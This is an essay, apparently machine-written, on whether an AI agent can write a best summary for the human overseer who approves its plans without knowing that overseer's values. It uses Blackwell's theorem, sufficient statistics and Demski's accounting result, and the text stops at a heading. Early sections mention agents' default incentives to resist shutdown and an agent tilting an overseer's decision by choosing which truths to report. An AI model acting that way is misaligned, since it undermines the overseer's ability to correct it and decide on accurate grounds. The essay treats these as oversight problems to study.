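# Whether a best summary of a decision exists without assuming the reader's values

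## The problem of deciding from a summary

An AI agent that works on someone's behalf regularly has to ask permission. It may have read an entire code repository, run tests and compared several designs to arrive at a plan, but the person who must approve the plan, the overseer, has only a few minutes. The agent therefore has to summarize what it knows, and the overseer decides from the summary. One summary may be best for every overseer, or the best summary may depend on the overseer's values, in which case the agent needs to know something about those values before it can write a good one.

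The shortage of attention is easy to observe. In *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), ten software practitioners described how they review the plans that coding agents write before changing any code. Six skimmed the plans, capped the time they spent or simply passed through the review. One read at most a page before accepting, and reported that reading a skipped section would have saved half an hour during deployment. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or meant to inspect the finished code instead. The sample is small and came from the researchers' own professional networks, so the proportions mean little. Better layout only partly solves the problem. When Felder and colleagues gave 16 developers a structured, editable plan, the developers reported more control over the agent's intended work but also spent longer reviewing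 it.

Overseers could not solve this problem by being more diligent either. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list what a conscientious overseer would have to follow: the agent's reasoning traces, tool choices, tool inputs, plans, exchanges with other modules, and final output. This material is long and dense, and it arrives faster than a person can review it.

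The reason for an AI system to ask permission comes from work on corrigibility. *New paper* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the original definition: an AI system is corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though rational agents have default incentives to resist shutdown or changes to their preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates the conditions behind that definition. The agent shuts down when asked, neither stops people from pressing the shutdown button nor tries to get it pressed, builds only successors that also respect shutdown commands, and otherwise pursues its ordinary goal. Deference is the closely related habit of leaving a decision to the overseer instead of acting on one's own estimate of what the overseer wants. *The Oversight Game*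 (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models it as a choice between acting and asking, in which the human cannot override an agent that chooses to act. An agent that asks hands over the decision, but the overseer learns what the agent knows only if the agent writes it down. The overseer can read only so much, so the agent has to summarize.

Formal models of deference can leave out the step of reporting the situation to the human. In Overman and Bayati's model, the human's corrective process takes the situation itself as an input, so no one has to write a report. Nayebi's model lets the agent send messages and rewards it when every sentence is true. But if "the proposal is cheap" and "the proposal is safe" are both true, they earn the same reward for truthfulness, regardless of which one the overseer needed to hear.

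An agent can also influence its overseer by choosing which truths to report. This matters because *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing them. Stuart Armstrong's 2018 essay *The limits of corrigibility* gives an example. An ageing billionaire who is writing his will asks his valet for the family photo albums, to help him divide his money among his grandnephews. He has no time to go through them all, so the valet can tilt the will by putting certain photographs on top. A representative selection would be better, and it would be better still to ask the billionaire what criteria he wants to use and pick photographs that bear on them. (The essay goes on to argue that strong corrigibility requires working out a person's values, which is the root of the circularity objection.) *Corrigibility*,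 a 2017 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, uses the word more broadly, to include helping people stay informed, make better decisions, clarify their preferences and remain in control. In this sense, a badly chosen summary is already a failure of corrigibility, even if the agent would shut down when asked.

### States, readers and the value of a summary

Most of the mathematics applies to any reader, meaning whoever uses the summary to decide. An "overseer" is a reader whose summary is written by an AI agent that defers to them.

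A state is a full description of the facts that bear on the decision. We assume that the agent knows the state and the reader does not. In practice, an agent can miss relevant facts. A practitioner interviewed by Felder and colleagues described a plan that overlooked a network constraint documented deep in another team's wiki. The constraint made the proposed dependency impossible, and no summary of what the agent knew could have revealed it. The assumption is still useful because it separates the difficulty of finding things out from the difficulty of passing them on.

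The reader starts with a prior, which gives each state a probability, and a set of actions to choose from. A utility function gives a number for how good each action is for the reader in each state. Bertschinger and Rauh (2014), in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, call the prior, the actions and the utility function together a decision problem. The reader's values enter this problem only through the utility function.

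A summary is a rule, possibly random, that assigns a message to each state. What a reader learns from a message depends on the whole rule. An overseer who reads "no problems found" learns a good deal if the agent would have reported any problem it knew of, and almost nothing if the agent always sends those words. Bertschinger and Rauh state that to choose the best action, the decision-maker has to know or estimate both the prior and the rule that produces the messages. A rule with no randomness divides the states into groups (a partition), and the reader learns only which group the state is in.

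Capacity is the number of different messages the reader can take in. *Bins* (Whitmeyer, 2026) uses the same limit and connects it to storage. A record of *b* bits can distinguish at most 2^*b* possibilities, so one bit allows two messages. Whitmeyer also interprets the limit as the effort of sharing a vocabulary, since people have to learn, remember and consistently apply every category they add. This second interpretation fits overseers fairly well, because an agent could invent a code with a separate symbol for each of a million states and transmit it instantly, but the overseer would not understand the message.

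The value of a summary is the expected utility a reader gets by acting optimally on its messages. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, break the calculation into steps. For each message, find the action with the highest expected utility given what the message reveals about the state. Weight that utility by the probability of receiving the message. Then add up over all the messages. If *p*(*s*) is the prior probability of state *s*, σ(*m*|*s*) the probability that the rule sends message *m* in that state, and *u*(*s*,*a*) the utility of action *a*, the value is

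$$V(\sigma)=\sum_m \max_a \sum_s p(s)\,\sigma(m\mid s)\,u(s,a).$$

The maximum is inside the sum over messages because the reader may choose a different action after each one. It is outside the sum over states because the reader must choose one action for all the states that a message leaves open, which is why a short report can lead to worse decisions.

It is a strong assumption that people who skim a summary will act optimally on it. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a message can be shorter than the raw material and keep everything relevant to the receiver's task, yet still not be the best message for a receiver of limited ability, who may find it hard to use. So two overseers with identical values but different training might well need different reports. Assuming ideal readers removes that source of disagreement, so if ideal readers with the same prior and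 the same available actions still want different summaries, their utility functions must differ.

### A proposal with four possible states

Suppose an agent proposes a piece of work that is cheap or expensive, and safe or harmful. Each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. The reader can approve or decline, and declining always has a value of 0. The value of approving differs among three readers.

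| State | Cost reader | Harm reader | Strict reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and safe | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Cheap and harmful | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Expensive and safe | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Expensive and harmful | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The cost reader considers only the proposal's price, and the harm reader considers only its danger. The strict reader wants the proposal to be both cheap and safe, and counts every other case as a loss.

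With no information, approving is worth 0 on average to the cost reader and the harm reader, the same as declining. It is worth 1/4 − 3/4 = −0.5 to the strict reader, who therefore declines and gets 0. So all three readers get 0 without information. With the full facts, the cost reader would approve in the two cheap states and the harm reader in the two safe states, and each would average 0.5. The strict reader would approve in one state out of four and average 0.25. These averages are the most that any summary could be worth to each reader.

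Reporting the full facts requires four possible messages, or two bits. If the reader has room for only one bit, the agent can use it to answer "cheap or expensive?". The calculation for the cost reader is then as follows.

- The message is "cheap" with probability 1/2. The state is then cheap and safe or cheap and harmful, with equal chances. Approving pays +1 in both, so the reader approves and gets 1.
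- The message is "expensive" with probability 1/2. Approving would pay −1 in both of the remaining states, so the reader declines and gets 0.

The value is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.5. The formula also gives 0.5, because the better action contributes 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2 for "cheap" and 0 for "expensive".

The cost reader could not have done better with the full facts. The report contains one of the agent's two bits, which is half of the information by a simple count but has all of the value for this reader. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) makes the general point that one has to consider both how much information a message preserves and how much of that information is relevant to the given utility function.

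Whether a summary loses anything depends on who will read it. A summary is lossless for a class of readers if it leaves every one of them as well off as the full facts would, and lossy if it discards something that at least one of them would have used. If the class contains only cost readers, "cheap or expensive?" is lossless. Adding the harm reader makes it lossy, because it omits the one fact that reader's decision depends on. An agent that knows it is writing for cost readers has an easy choice. The choice is difficult when the capacity is too small for everything that somebody might need, and either the class is wide or the agent doesn't know which reader it has.

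### What "canonical" could mean

People who hope for a neutral summary may want quite different things, and it is easy to mistake evidence that one of them is possible for evidence that another is.

In the strictest sense, a canonical summary is one of a given capacity that is best for every reader in a stated class, and unique except for the names of its messages. (Replacing "cheap" and "expensive" with "yes" and "no" doesn't create a different summary, provided the reader knows the code.) Showing that a summary is canonical requires comparing summaries across all these readers at once. The standard tool for this is the Blackwell order, which ranks one summary above another when every reader does at least as well with it. Whitmeyer applies such a comparison to summaries of limited size, and calls a summary maximal if no other summary within the same limit does at least as well in every decision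 problem and strictly better in some. This is a much weaker property than being canonical, because several summaries can be maximal while different readers prefer different ones.

A more modest goal is to find the summary that scores best on a measure that doesn't refer to any reader. Engineers have long chosen summaries this way. Whitmeyer gives the example of a sensor that measures temperature precisely but has only four bins in which to record it. The classical problem, known as quantization, is to pick the bins, and a representative temperature for each, to minimize some measure of error, such as the average squared error. Engineers can solve this without asking what anyone will do with the readings. But the answer may not be neutral, because squared error treats a one-degree mistake near freezing like a one-degree mistake anywhere else, which will not suit a reader who only cares whether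 the pipes will burst.

Finally, most actual readers might want the same summary, even if no summary is best for every conceivable reader. Whether they do is an empirical question. In the four-state example, price and danger are independent, which keeps the arithmetic simple but gives the readers little reason to want the same summary. If cheap proposals were nearly always safe and expensive ones nearly always harmful, a single message about the price would serve all three readers almost equally well, and an agent could usually write a good summary without knowing which of them it was writing for.

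Two questions remain. The first is whether a canonical lossy summary exists when the capacity is too small for a lossless one. If none exists, an agent must use some knowledge of the overseer's values to decide what to report. The second question is whether it is then circular to consult the overseer to find out what those values favour.

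## Comparisons of information on which all readers agree

Some comparisons between summaries require no knowledge of the reader's values. If an agent blurs a clear report, no reader can gain from the change, whatever they want. Around 1950 the statistician David Blackwell and several colleagues worked out the converse, that if one summary is at least as good as another for every possible reader, the second is a blurred copy of the first.

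The technical word for blurring is garbling. A summary τ is a garbling of a summary σ if someone who sees only σ's message, and never the state, could produce τ's message from it. They may merge messages, add noise, or both. Let γ(*n*|*m*) be the probability that they turn message *m* into message *n*. The garbled summary then sends *n* in state *s* with probability

$$\tau(n\mid s)=\sum_m \gamma(n\mid m)\,\sigma(m\mid s).$$

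The state does not appear in γ, because whoever does the garbling cannot look at it.

QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* has a small numerical example that we can read as a safety review. A proposal is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and the review has three possible messages. The table gives the probability of each message.

| State | "Probably safe" | "Unclear" | "Probably harmful" |
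|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Harmful | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Suppose an editor finds "unclear" unhelpful and tosses a coin to replace it with one of the other two messages. A safe proposal now gets "probably safe" with probability 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, and a harmful one gets it with probability 0.25. The editor has garbled the review, and nobody can undo this using the edited version alone. A reader who saw "probably safe" in the original could be 6/7 sure that the proposal was safe, but a reader who sees it in the edited version can be only 3/4 sure. Further processing can only pull beliefs back towards the prior, so it cannot restore the 6/7.

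No reader does better with the edited version than with the original, whatever their utility function, but some do equally well. Both versions are worth 0.25 to a reader who gains 1 by approving a safe proposal and loses 1 by approving a harmful one. This reader has no reason to prefer either action after "unclear", so they lose nothing from the coin toss. To a more cautious reader, who loses 2 by approving a harmful proposal, the original is worth 0.2 and the edited version 0.125.

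### Blackwell's theorem

Take any two summaries σ and τ of the same states. According to Blackwell's theorem, these statements are equivalent:

- τ is a garbling of σ.
- Every reader does at least as well with σ as with τ, whatever their utility function and whatever actions they can choose from.

The resulting ranking is the Blackwell order. Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman introduced the comparison by value to decision-makers. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) then proposed the comparison by garbling. An "experiment" in this literature is any rule that produces messages from states. Sherman and Stein each showed that the two comparisons agree when the number of possible messages is finite, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof that removed this restriction.

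One direction is easy to prove. Suppose τ is a garbling of σ, and let *a*(*n*) be the action that some reader would take after receiving message *n* from τ. Now give this reader σ instead. On receiving *m*, they can draw an *n* at random with the probabilities γ(*n*|*m*) and take the action *a*(*n*). In every state, this procedure produces each *n* exactly as often as τ does, so the reader's expected utility is

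$$\sum_s p(s)\sum_m \sigma(m\mid s)\sum_n \gamma(n\mid m)\,u(s,a(n))=\sum_s p(s)\sum_n \tau(n\mid s)\,u(s,a(n))=V(\tau).$$

A reader who has σ can imitate τ, so the best response to σ must be at least as good as the best response to τ. Therefore *V*(σ) ≥ *V*(τ). This holds for any *u*, so an agent can be sure that garbling will not help its overseer even if it has no idea what the overseer wants.

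The theorem also covers readers who disagree about the facts. Bertschinger and Rauh show that a reader with prior *q* and utility function *u* ranks summaries exactly as a reader with prior *p* and utility function *u*(*s*,*a*) × *q*(*s*)/*p*(*s*) would, provided *p* gives every state some probability. For example, a reader who thinks harmful proposals are twice as common as safe ones wants the same reviews as one who thinks they are equally common but counts the harm double. A comparison that holds for every utility function therefore also holds for every prior.

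### Constructing the reader who disagrees

The other direction is harder to prove. If τ is not a garbling of σ, then some reader must do strictly better with τ, and proving this requires finding such a reader. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2024) gives a short proof, based on an argument by the economist Henrique de Oliveira, that starts from what each summary enables a reader to do.

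A reader with a given summary chooses how to respond to each message, possibly at random. The summary and the response together determine how likely each action is in each state. A behaviour is the table of these probabilities, *d*(*a*|*s*). A reader with the full facts can attain every behaviour, while one who always gets the same message can attain only those that don't depend on the state.

1. Let the available actions be the messages of τ, so that acting means announcing one of them. A reader who receives τ can simply repeat what they receive. If a reader who receives σ could attain the same behaviour, their response would be a recipe for turning σ into τ, and τ would be a garbling of σ after all. So the behaviour "repeat τ" lies outside the set of behaviours attainable with σ.
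2. The set attainable with σ is convex, because a reader can toss a coin to choose between two responses, and it is also closed and bounded. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat boundary fits between any such set and a point outside it. In numbers, there is a weight *v*(*s*,*a*) for each pair of state and action such that the total Σ *v*(*s*,*a*) *d*(*a*|*s*) is larger for "repeat τ" than for anything attainable with σ.
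3. Turn the weights into a utility function by setting *u*(*s*,*a*) = *v*(*s*,*a*)/*p*(*s*). When this reader computes expected utility, the prior cancels and the weighted total remains. The reader therefore does strictly better with τ.

We can carry this out for the four-state proposal. Let σ be the cost message (cheap or expensive) and τ the harm message (safe or harmful). Declining is always worth 0, so we only need to list the probability of approving in each state, in the order cheap and safe, cheap and harmful, expensive and safe, expensive and harmful. A reader with the cost message has to use one probability, *x*, in both cheap states and another, *y*, in both expensive ones, which gives (*x*, *x*, *y*, *y*). A reader with the harm message can approve exactly the safe proposals, which gives (1, 0, 1, 0).

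With weights (+1, −1, +1, −1), the total is *x* − *x* + *y* − *y* = 0 for the cost message, whatever *x* and *y* are, and 2 for approving the safe proposals, so these weights separate the two. They are the harm reader's utilities from the earlier table. (Dividing by the prior multiplies them all by four, which doesn't change any choice.) Since each state has probability 1/4, the harm reader gets an expected utility of 0 from the cost message and 2/4 = 0.5 from the harm message.

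The dissenting reader in this example is a sensible person who dislikes harm, but the proof does not guarantee that the dissenter will be sensible. The hyperplane may produce utilities that no actual overseer has, so two summaries can be unranked in the Blackwell order even though everyone who will ever read them prefers the same one.

The dissenting reader may also need more options than actual readers have. Bertschinger and Rauh give an example with three states, which we can describe as three backups of a database, exactly one of them corrupt, each with the same probability. A *naming report* identifies the corrupt backup half of the time and is otherwise blank. A *clearing report* always certifies one of the two sound backups, picked at random. Any reader with only two actions does at least as well with the naming report. But consider an engineer who has to restore one of the three, gaining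 1 from a sound backup and losing 5 from the corrupt one. With the clearing report the engineer restores the certified backup and always gains 1. With the naming report, the engineer gains 1 half of the time and otherwise has to guess, for an average of (1 + 1 − 5)/3 = −1. The naming report is therefore worth 0 overall. (The paper prints −2 for this value, but the calculation gives 0.)

So all possible overseers may agree on which of two reports is better when an agent brings them a single proposal to approve or decline, but disagree when it offers three alternatives. Bertschinger and Rauh note that this effect is limited by the number of messages in τ. If τ has *k* messages and σ is better than τ for all readers with up to *k* actions, then σ is better for every reader.

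### Partitions and the pairs that nobody can rank

The Blackwell order is simpler for partitions, which are summaries without randomness. One partition refines another if each of its groups lies inside one of the other's groups. Liang calls the less detailed partition a coarsening. A partition σ is at least as good as a partition τ for every reader exactly when σ refines τ.

If σ refines τ, every reader does at least as well with σ, since merging groups is a kind of garbling. Now suppose σ does not refine τ. Then σ groups together two states, *s* and *t*, that τ separates. Assume for simplicity that they are equally likely, and imagine a reader who gains 1 by approving in *s*, loses 1 by approving in *t*, and is indifferent everywhere else. Under σ the gain and loss cancel, so σ is worth nothing to this reader. Under τ the reader can approve in *s* and decline in *t*, so τ is worth the probability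 of *s*.

If the class includes readers with every possible utility function, a summary that merges any two possible states leaves some reader worse off, so the only lossless summary identifies the state exactly.

In the four-state example, the cost message groups the two cheap states, and the harm message groups the two safe states. Each message separates the pair that the other groups, so neither partition refines the other and the messages cannot be ranked. The same is true of any two different partitions with the same number of groups, because a proper refinement always has more groups.

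| Reader | Cost message | Harm message | Both messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost reader | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Harm reader | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Strict reader | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Neither message alone helps the strict reader. After "cheap", the proposal is still as likely to be harmful as safe, so approving is worth (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Approving is also worth 0 after "safe". This reader needs both messages to identify the one state in which they should approve.

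An order that leaves some pairs unranked is a partial order. When two summaries are unranked, an agent might still hope for a unique compromise, called a least common improvement. This is a summary that is at least as good as both for every reader and is a garbling of every other such summary. For the cost and harm messages, it is the pair of messages together. Any summary that always lets a reader work out both the price and the danger must identify the state, so a less detailed summary would not be enough. Similarly, for any two partitions, the least common improvement groups states together only if both partitions do.

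An order is a lattice if every pair has both a least common improvement and a greatest common garbling. When summaries can be noisy, the Blackwell order is a lattice only if there are no more than two states. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2026) explains the two-state case with a picture. For a reader with two actions, the picture plots the probability of choosing the first action in one state against its probability in the other. The points that a summary makes attainable form a convex polygon that is symmetric about the centre of the unit square and touches the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). A more informative summary has a larger polygon. A rubber band stretched around the polygons of two summaries encloses another convex, symmetric polygon. Every such polygon belongs to some summary, so this one belongs to the least common improvement of the two.

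With three states the polygons become solids inside a cube, and some solids that look suitable do not come from any summary. Bertschinger and Rauh use this fact to give an example of two summaries with no greatest common garbling. Each summary has three messages, arranged in a circle. In the first, state *i* leads to message *i* with probability 1/3 and to the next message around the circle with probability 2/3. The second swaps these probabilities. The solid of a greatest common garbling would have to equal the overlap of the two summaries' solids. But that overlap has triangular faces, and a solid that comes from a summary cannot have triangular faces because each of its faces is symmetric about its own centre.

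The same example gives a finite collection of two-message summaries with no least common improvement. Some pair of summaries must also lack one, because if every pair had one, combining the summaries two at a time would give one for the whole collection.

This result has limited practical importance because it depends on noise. An agent that knows the state can restrict itself to partitions, and then a unique compromise exists. But the compromise is always at least as long as each summary it reconciles. For the cost and harm readers, it needs all four messages, which make up the full report the agent was trying to shorten.

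### Sufficient statistics

A summary that serves every possible reader cannot merge any states, so a shorter lossless summary is possible only for a narrower class of readers. A natural choice, common in statistics, is readers who use data, such as a list of coin tosses, only to learn about something else, such as whether the coin is biased.

A statistic is any function of the data. A statistic *T* is sufficient for an unknown quantity θ if, once we know the value of *T*, the probabilities of the remaining details of the data do not depend on θ. Nothing else, "not even the original data", can then add evidence about θ, as the online notes *Sufficient Statistics* put it.

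Suppose an agent watches three independent tosses of a coin that is either fair or biased to land heads three times out of four, with equal prior probability. The agent's readers care only about whether the coin is biased. The biased coin produces any particular sequence with *k* heads with probability (3/4)^*k* × (1/4)^(3−*k*) = 3^*k*/64, and the fair coin produces it with probability 8/64. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin is biased is 3^*k*/(3^*k* + 8), which depends on the number of heads and not on their order.

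| Heads | Sequences | Probability that the coin is biased |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | TTT | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 |
| 1 | HTT, THT, TTH | 3/11 ≈ 0.27 |
| 2 | HHT, HTH, THH | 9/17 ≈ 0.53 |
| 3 | HHH | 27/35 ≈ 0.77 |

The number of heads is therefore sufficient, and the agent can report it using four possible messages instead of eight. The saving grows quickly with the number of tosses. A thousand tosses have 2^1000 possible sequences but only 1,001 possible counts, which fit into ten bits.

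Garbling also shows why the count loses no information about the coin. A reader who knows that there were two heads can write down one of the three arrangements at random. The invented sequence may differ from the real one, but for either coin the two have the same distribution. The full sequence is therefore a garbling of the count, as evidence about the coin. The count is also a garbling of the sequence, since anyone can add up the heads. By Blackwell's theorem, every reader who cares only about the coin does equally well with either.

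A sufficient statistic can contain unnecessary information. The number of heads in the first 500 tosses and the number in the last 500 are together sufficient, but reporting both needs many more messages than reporting the total. A statistic is necessary if we can compute it from any sufficient statistic without going back to the data, and a minimal sufficient statistic is both necessary and sufficient. The total number of heads is minimal here because any two sequences with different totals lead to different probabilities that the coin is biased, so a statistic that gave them the same value would discard evidence.

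A minimal sufficient statistic comes close to the neutral summary that an agent would like to have. It is the shortest lossless report for a whole class of readers, and any two minimal sufficient statistics for the same model differ only in the names of their messages. But such a statistic is neutral only within that model. If a reader suspects that somebody swapped the coin halfway through, five heads followed by five tails is very different evidence from alternating heads and tails, but the count of heads is the same for both. Likewise, "three of the hundred tests failed" may be all that a reader needs if the failures are interchangeable, but it is a poor report for someone who would cancel the release if any of the three involved payments.

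### Readers who care about the same system

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, extended this idea to decision-makers who do not yet know what they will have to decide. He started from an old theorem by the cyberneticists Conant and Ashby, titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, argues that they proved much less than this title states. Their proof assumes that the regulator, the part that chooses the actions, observes the system perfectly. It shows only that the output of a regulator with no unnecessary randomness is determined by the system's state, so a device that copied its input to its output would count as a "model".

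Wentworth's replacement, which *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a later essay, notes that others have named the "Gooder Regulator" theorem, adds a shortage of memory. The regulator first sees some data and must decide what to keep. Later it learns which decision it faces, and acts on what it kept. The result depends on four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- It has to carry information from the first stage to the second.
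- It keeps as little information as it can without making its decisions worse.
- The later decisions vary enough that, whenever two sets of data imply different probabilities for the system, at least one decision has a different best action in the two cases.

The data in the theorem correspond to the state that the agent knows, what the regulator keeps corresponds to the summary, and the later decision corresponds to a reader whose utility function the agent did not know when writing. All these readers care about the same system, and care about the rest of the state only as evidence about it. The theorem then implies that the shortest lossless summary merges two states exactly when they lead to the same posterior, meaning the same probabilities for the system given the evidence.

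The proof has two cases. If two states imply the same posterior, every reader in the class has the same best action in both, so a summary doesn't need separate messages for them. If they imply different posteriors, some event in the system is more probable in one state than in the other. A reader offered a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, at a price between the two probabilities, should buy in one state and refuse in the other. A summary that merged the states would lead this reader to the wrong choice in one of them. In the coin example, a reader offered a ticket on "the coin is biased" at a price of 0.4 should refuse after one head and buy after two, so no lossless summary for this class can merge those counts.

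Wentworth concludes that the retained information "definitely has to store exactly the posterior", but a later comment on the essay corrects this. The summary needs to preserve only the grouping, which can be the same for systems with different posteriors. Recovering the posterior requires both the summary and the regulator's best strategies, so the regulator as a whole has to encode it.

Suppose the biased coin lands heads nine times out of ten instead of three out of four. The shortest lossless summary of three tosses is still the number of heads, with the same four groups. But "two heads" now implies a probability of bias of 0.081/(0.081 + 0.125) ≈ 0.39, down from 0.53, so the reader with the ticket priced at 0.4 should refuse it. The reader cannot tell which probability is correct from the words "two heads" without knowing how often each coin lands heads. Similarly, a report can separate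 every pair of states that needs separating and still be useless to an overseer who cannot work out what its messages imply. The theorem excludes this problem by assuming that the reader decides optimally.

### How much this settles

A canonical summary therefore exists for a fairly wide class of readers, and the agent can find it without knowing any reader's utility function, though it must know what the readers care about. In the four-state example, if the system is the price, the canonical summary is the cost message, and the harm reader is outside the class. If the system is the price and the danger together, the canonical summary is the full two-bit report. Choosing the system is a judgement about values, but a much weaker one than choosing a utility function. An agent might reasonably guess that its overseer cares about outages and not about the wording of log files, without knowing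 how many hours of delay the overseer would accept to avoid an outage.

Knowing more about the reader makes the lossless summary shorter. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* notes that, for a known utility function, it is enough to model the outcome's utility, not its other features. The reader with the ticket priced at 0.4 needs only one bit about the original coin, which is whether it landed heads at most once or at least twice. The agent must know the price to write that message. To serve readers with every possible price, its message must distinguish all four counts.

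The Gooder Regulator summary also preserves distinctions that few people would ever use. It separates a 3.0% posterior probability of an outage from a 3.1% one, because a conceivable reader would change their decision at 3.05%. If an agent knew that nobody in its actual audience had a threshold between those two values, it could merge them without making any of those readers' decisions worse.

A lossless summary can be very long. Suppose a large software migration raises 2,000 yes-or-no questions about what will break. The agent knows all the answers, any combination was possible beforehand, and readers may care about any of the questions. Each combination implies a different posterior, so the shortest lossless summary needs 2^2000 possible messages, or 2,000 bits. Printed as a checklist with fifty lines to a page, it would fill forty pages. The practitioner in Felder and colleagues' interviews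 who read at most one page would see only fifty of the answers, and the theorem does not determine which fifty the agent should include.

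## Why the best short summary depends on the reader's utility function

There are more than 10^100 ways to choose fifty questions out of 2,000, and every choice is the best fifty-bit report for some reader. For example, a team that runs fifty of the affected services must decide whether to take each one offline during the migration, so it needs the answers about those fifty, while a team that runs fifty other services needs a different report.

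This is also true of summaries that look nothing like checklists. For any way of dividing the states into groups, some reader prefers that division to every other with the same number of groups.

### A reader for every partition

Suppose every state has nonzero probability and the states are partitioned into *k* groups in any way. A reader has *k* actions, one for each group, and gains 1 by choosing the action that matches the group containing the true state, and nothing otherwise. If the summary is this partition, the reader always knows the group and so always gains 1, the maximum.

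Suppose another summary with *k* messages is also worth 1 to this reader. Then the reader never makes a mistake, so each message can come from only one group of states. Every group needs at least one message, and there are only as many messages as groups, so each group has exactly one message, which its states always produce. The other summary is therefore the same partition with its messages renamed. This holds even if random summaries are allowed.

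If a summary can use *k* different messages to describe *n* states, and *k* is more than 1 but less than *n*, there are at least two ways to divide the states into *k* groups. Each is the only best summary for a different reader, so no summary of that size is best for both. One summary is best for all utility functions only when there is a single possible message, which carries no information, or when there are enough messages to identify the state.

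This is a stronger result than showing that some pairs of summaries can't be ranked. Even when two summaries can't be ranked, a third of the same length could still be better than both for every reader. The example of the reader who is rewarded for naming the right group rules this out.

In the four-state example, there are seven ways to divide the states into two groups. A randomized one-bit message could not be worth more to any reader than the best of these divisions, because once we fix how a reader will respond to each message, the agent can choose, in each state, the message that leads to the better response.

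| One-bit message | Cost reader | Harm reader | Strict reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap? | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe? | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both cheap and safe? | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cheap but harmful? | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Expensive but safe? | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Both expensive and harmful? | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Do price and danger point the same way? | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the three readers prefers a different message. "Both cheap and safe?" is the only one of any use to the strict reader. It is also worth 0.25 to the cost reader, half as much as "cheap?". The answer is "yes" with probability 1/4, in which case the cost reader approves and gains 1. After "no", one cheap proposal and two expensive ones remain possible, so the cost reader declines and misses the proposals that are cheap but harmful. An agent could choose this message as a compromise, but it would need a rule for weighing one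 reader's loss against another's gain.

The message in the last row is useless to all three readers. But a committee chair might call a meeting only when a proposal is cheap but harmful or expensive but safe, because cheap, safe proposals and expensive, harmful ones need no discussion. The last row is the only one-bit message that would always let the chair decide correctly whether to call a meeting.

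### Demski's theorem about accounting standards

Accountants have argued about a version of this problem for half a century. A company's accounts summarize a complicated state of affairs for people who lend or invest based on them, and somebody has to decide which summary companies must publish. In *The General Impossibility of Normative Accounting Standards* (1973), the accounting theorist Joel Demski asked whether general standards could settle that choice without referring to the tastes and beliefs of the people who use the accounts. The lecture notes *Unraveling* (2015) phrase the question as whether information systems can be completely ranked by how informative they are.

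Demski treats each accounting system as a partition of the states. He assumes that users are rational, so they know how the system sorts the states and they maximize expected utility. He also assumes that the systems cost nothing, so users judge each one only by the decisions it makes possible. These assumptions favor a universal standard, since confused users and expensive systems would only add reasons to disagree about which system is best.

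1. As in Blackwell's theorem for partitions, one system is at least as good as another for every user exactly when it refines the other.
2. Some partitions cross, so that neither refines the other. Demski's counterexample uses two partitions of four states. The cost message and the harm message are such a pair.
3. A score gives every system a number, and of any two numbers either one is larger or they are equal. If the score puts the first of two crossing systems above the second, some user prefers the second. The reverse order is wrong for a different user. A tie is wrong for both, because neither of them is indifferent.

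So no score that leaves out the user can rank every pair of reports correctly for everyone.

For example, one accounting system could report only whether a firm's customers have paid, and another only whether the stock in its warehouse has kept its value. A bank that expects repayment next month would want the first, while a buyer who plans to close the firm and sell the stock would want the second.

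A score can match every ranking that all users agree on. The number of groups in a partition is one such score, since refining a partition always adds groups. But when neither of two partitions refines the other, users disagree about which is better, so the score's ranking of the two must be based on something other than their agreement.

*Unraveling* explains the theorem by saying that whether precise good news is better than precise bad news depends on the decision. Suppose a migration has four equally likely outcomes: flawless, minor faults, major faults and lost data. Two reports each use three messages to describe the outcome. The *good-news report* distinguishes "flawless" from "minor faults" but has a single message for the two bad outcomes. The *bad-news report* distinguishes "major faults" from "lost data" but has a single message for the two good outcomes.

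A sales manager is deciding whether to announce the new system. Announcing it gains 1 if the migration was flawless and loses 1 otherwise. The good-news report is worth 0.25 to the manager, but the bad-news report is worth nothing, because "flawless or minor faults" makes a gain and a loss equally likely. An engineer is deciding whether to restore the old system. Restoring it gains 1 if data were lost and loses 1 otherwise, so the bad-news report is worth 0.25 to the engineer and the good-news report is worth nothing.

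*Conceptual frameworks of accounting from an information perspective* concludes that the choice of an accounting system is inevitably political, and gives two reasons: Demski's result that information systems have no universal ranking, and Kenneth Arrow's 1951 result that no rational preference relation describes how a society decides. Arrow's result concerns how to combine the preferences of several people, but Demski's problem arises even with a single user. An agent with one overseer has no competing preferences to reconcile, but it still cannot tell which message is better if it does not know whether that person is a cost reader or a harm reader.

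Demski's theorem leaves open whether a best report exists. It shows that some pairs of reports have no correct order, but one report could still rank above all the others. If systems cost nothing and any system were possible, full disclosure would rank highest, because it refines every other system. A limit on capacity rules out full disclosure. Then, by the argument about the reader who names the right group, every partition that uses the whole capacity is some reader's favourite.

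### Whether narrower classes of readers agree

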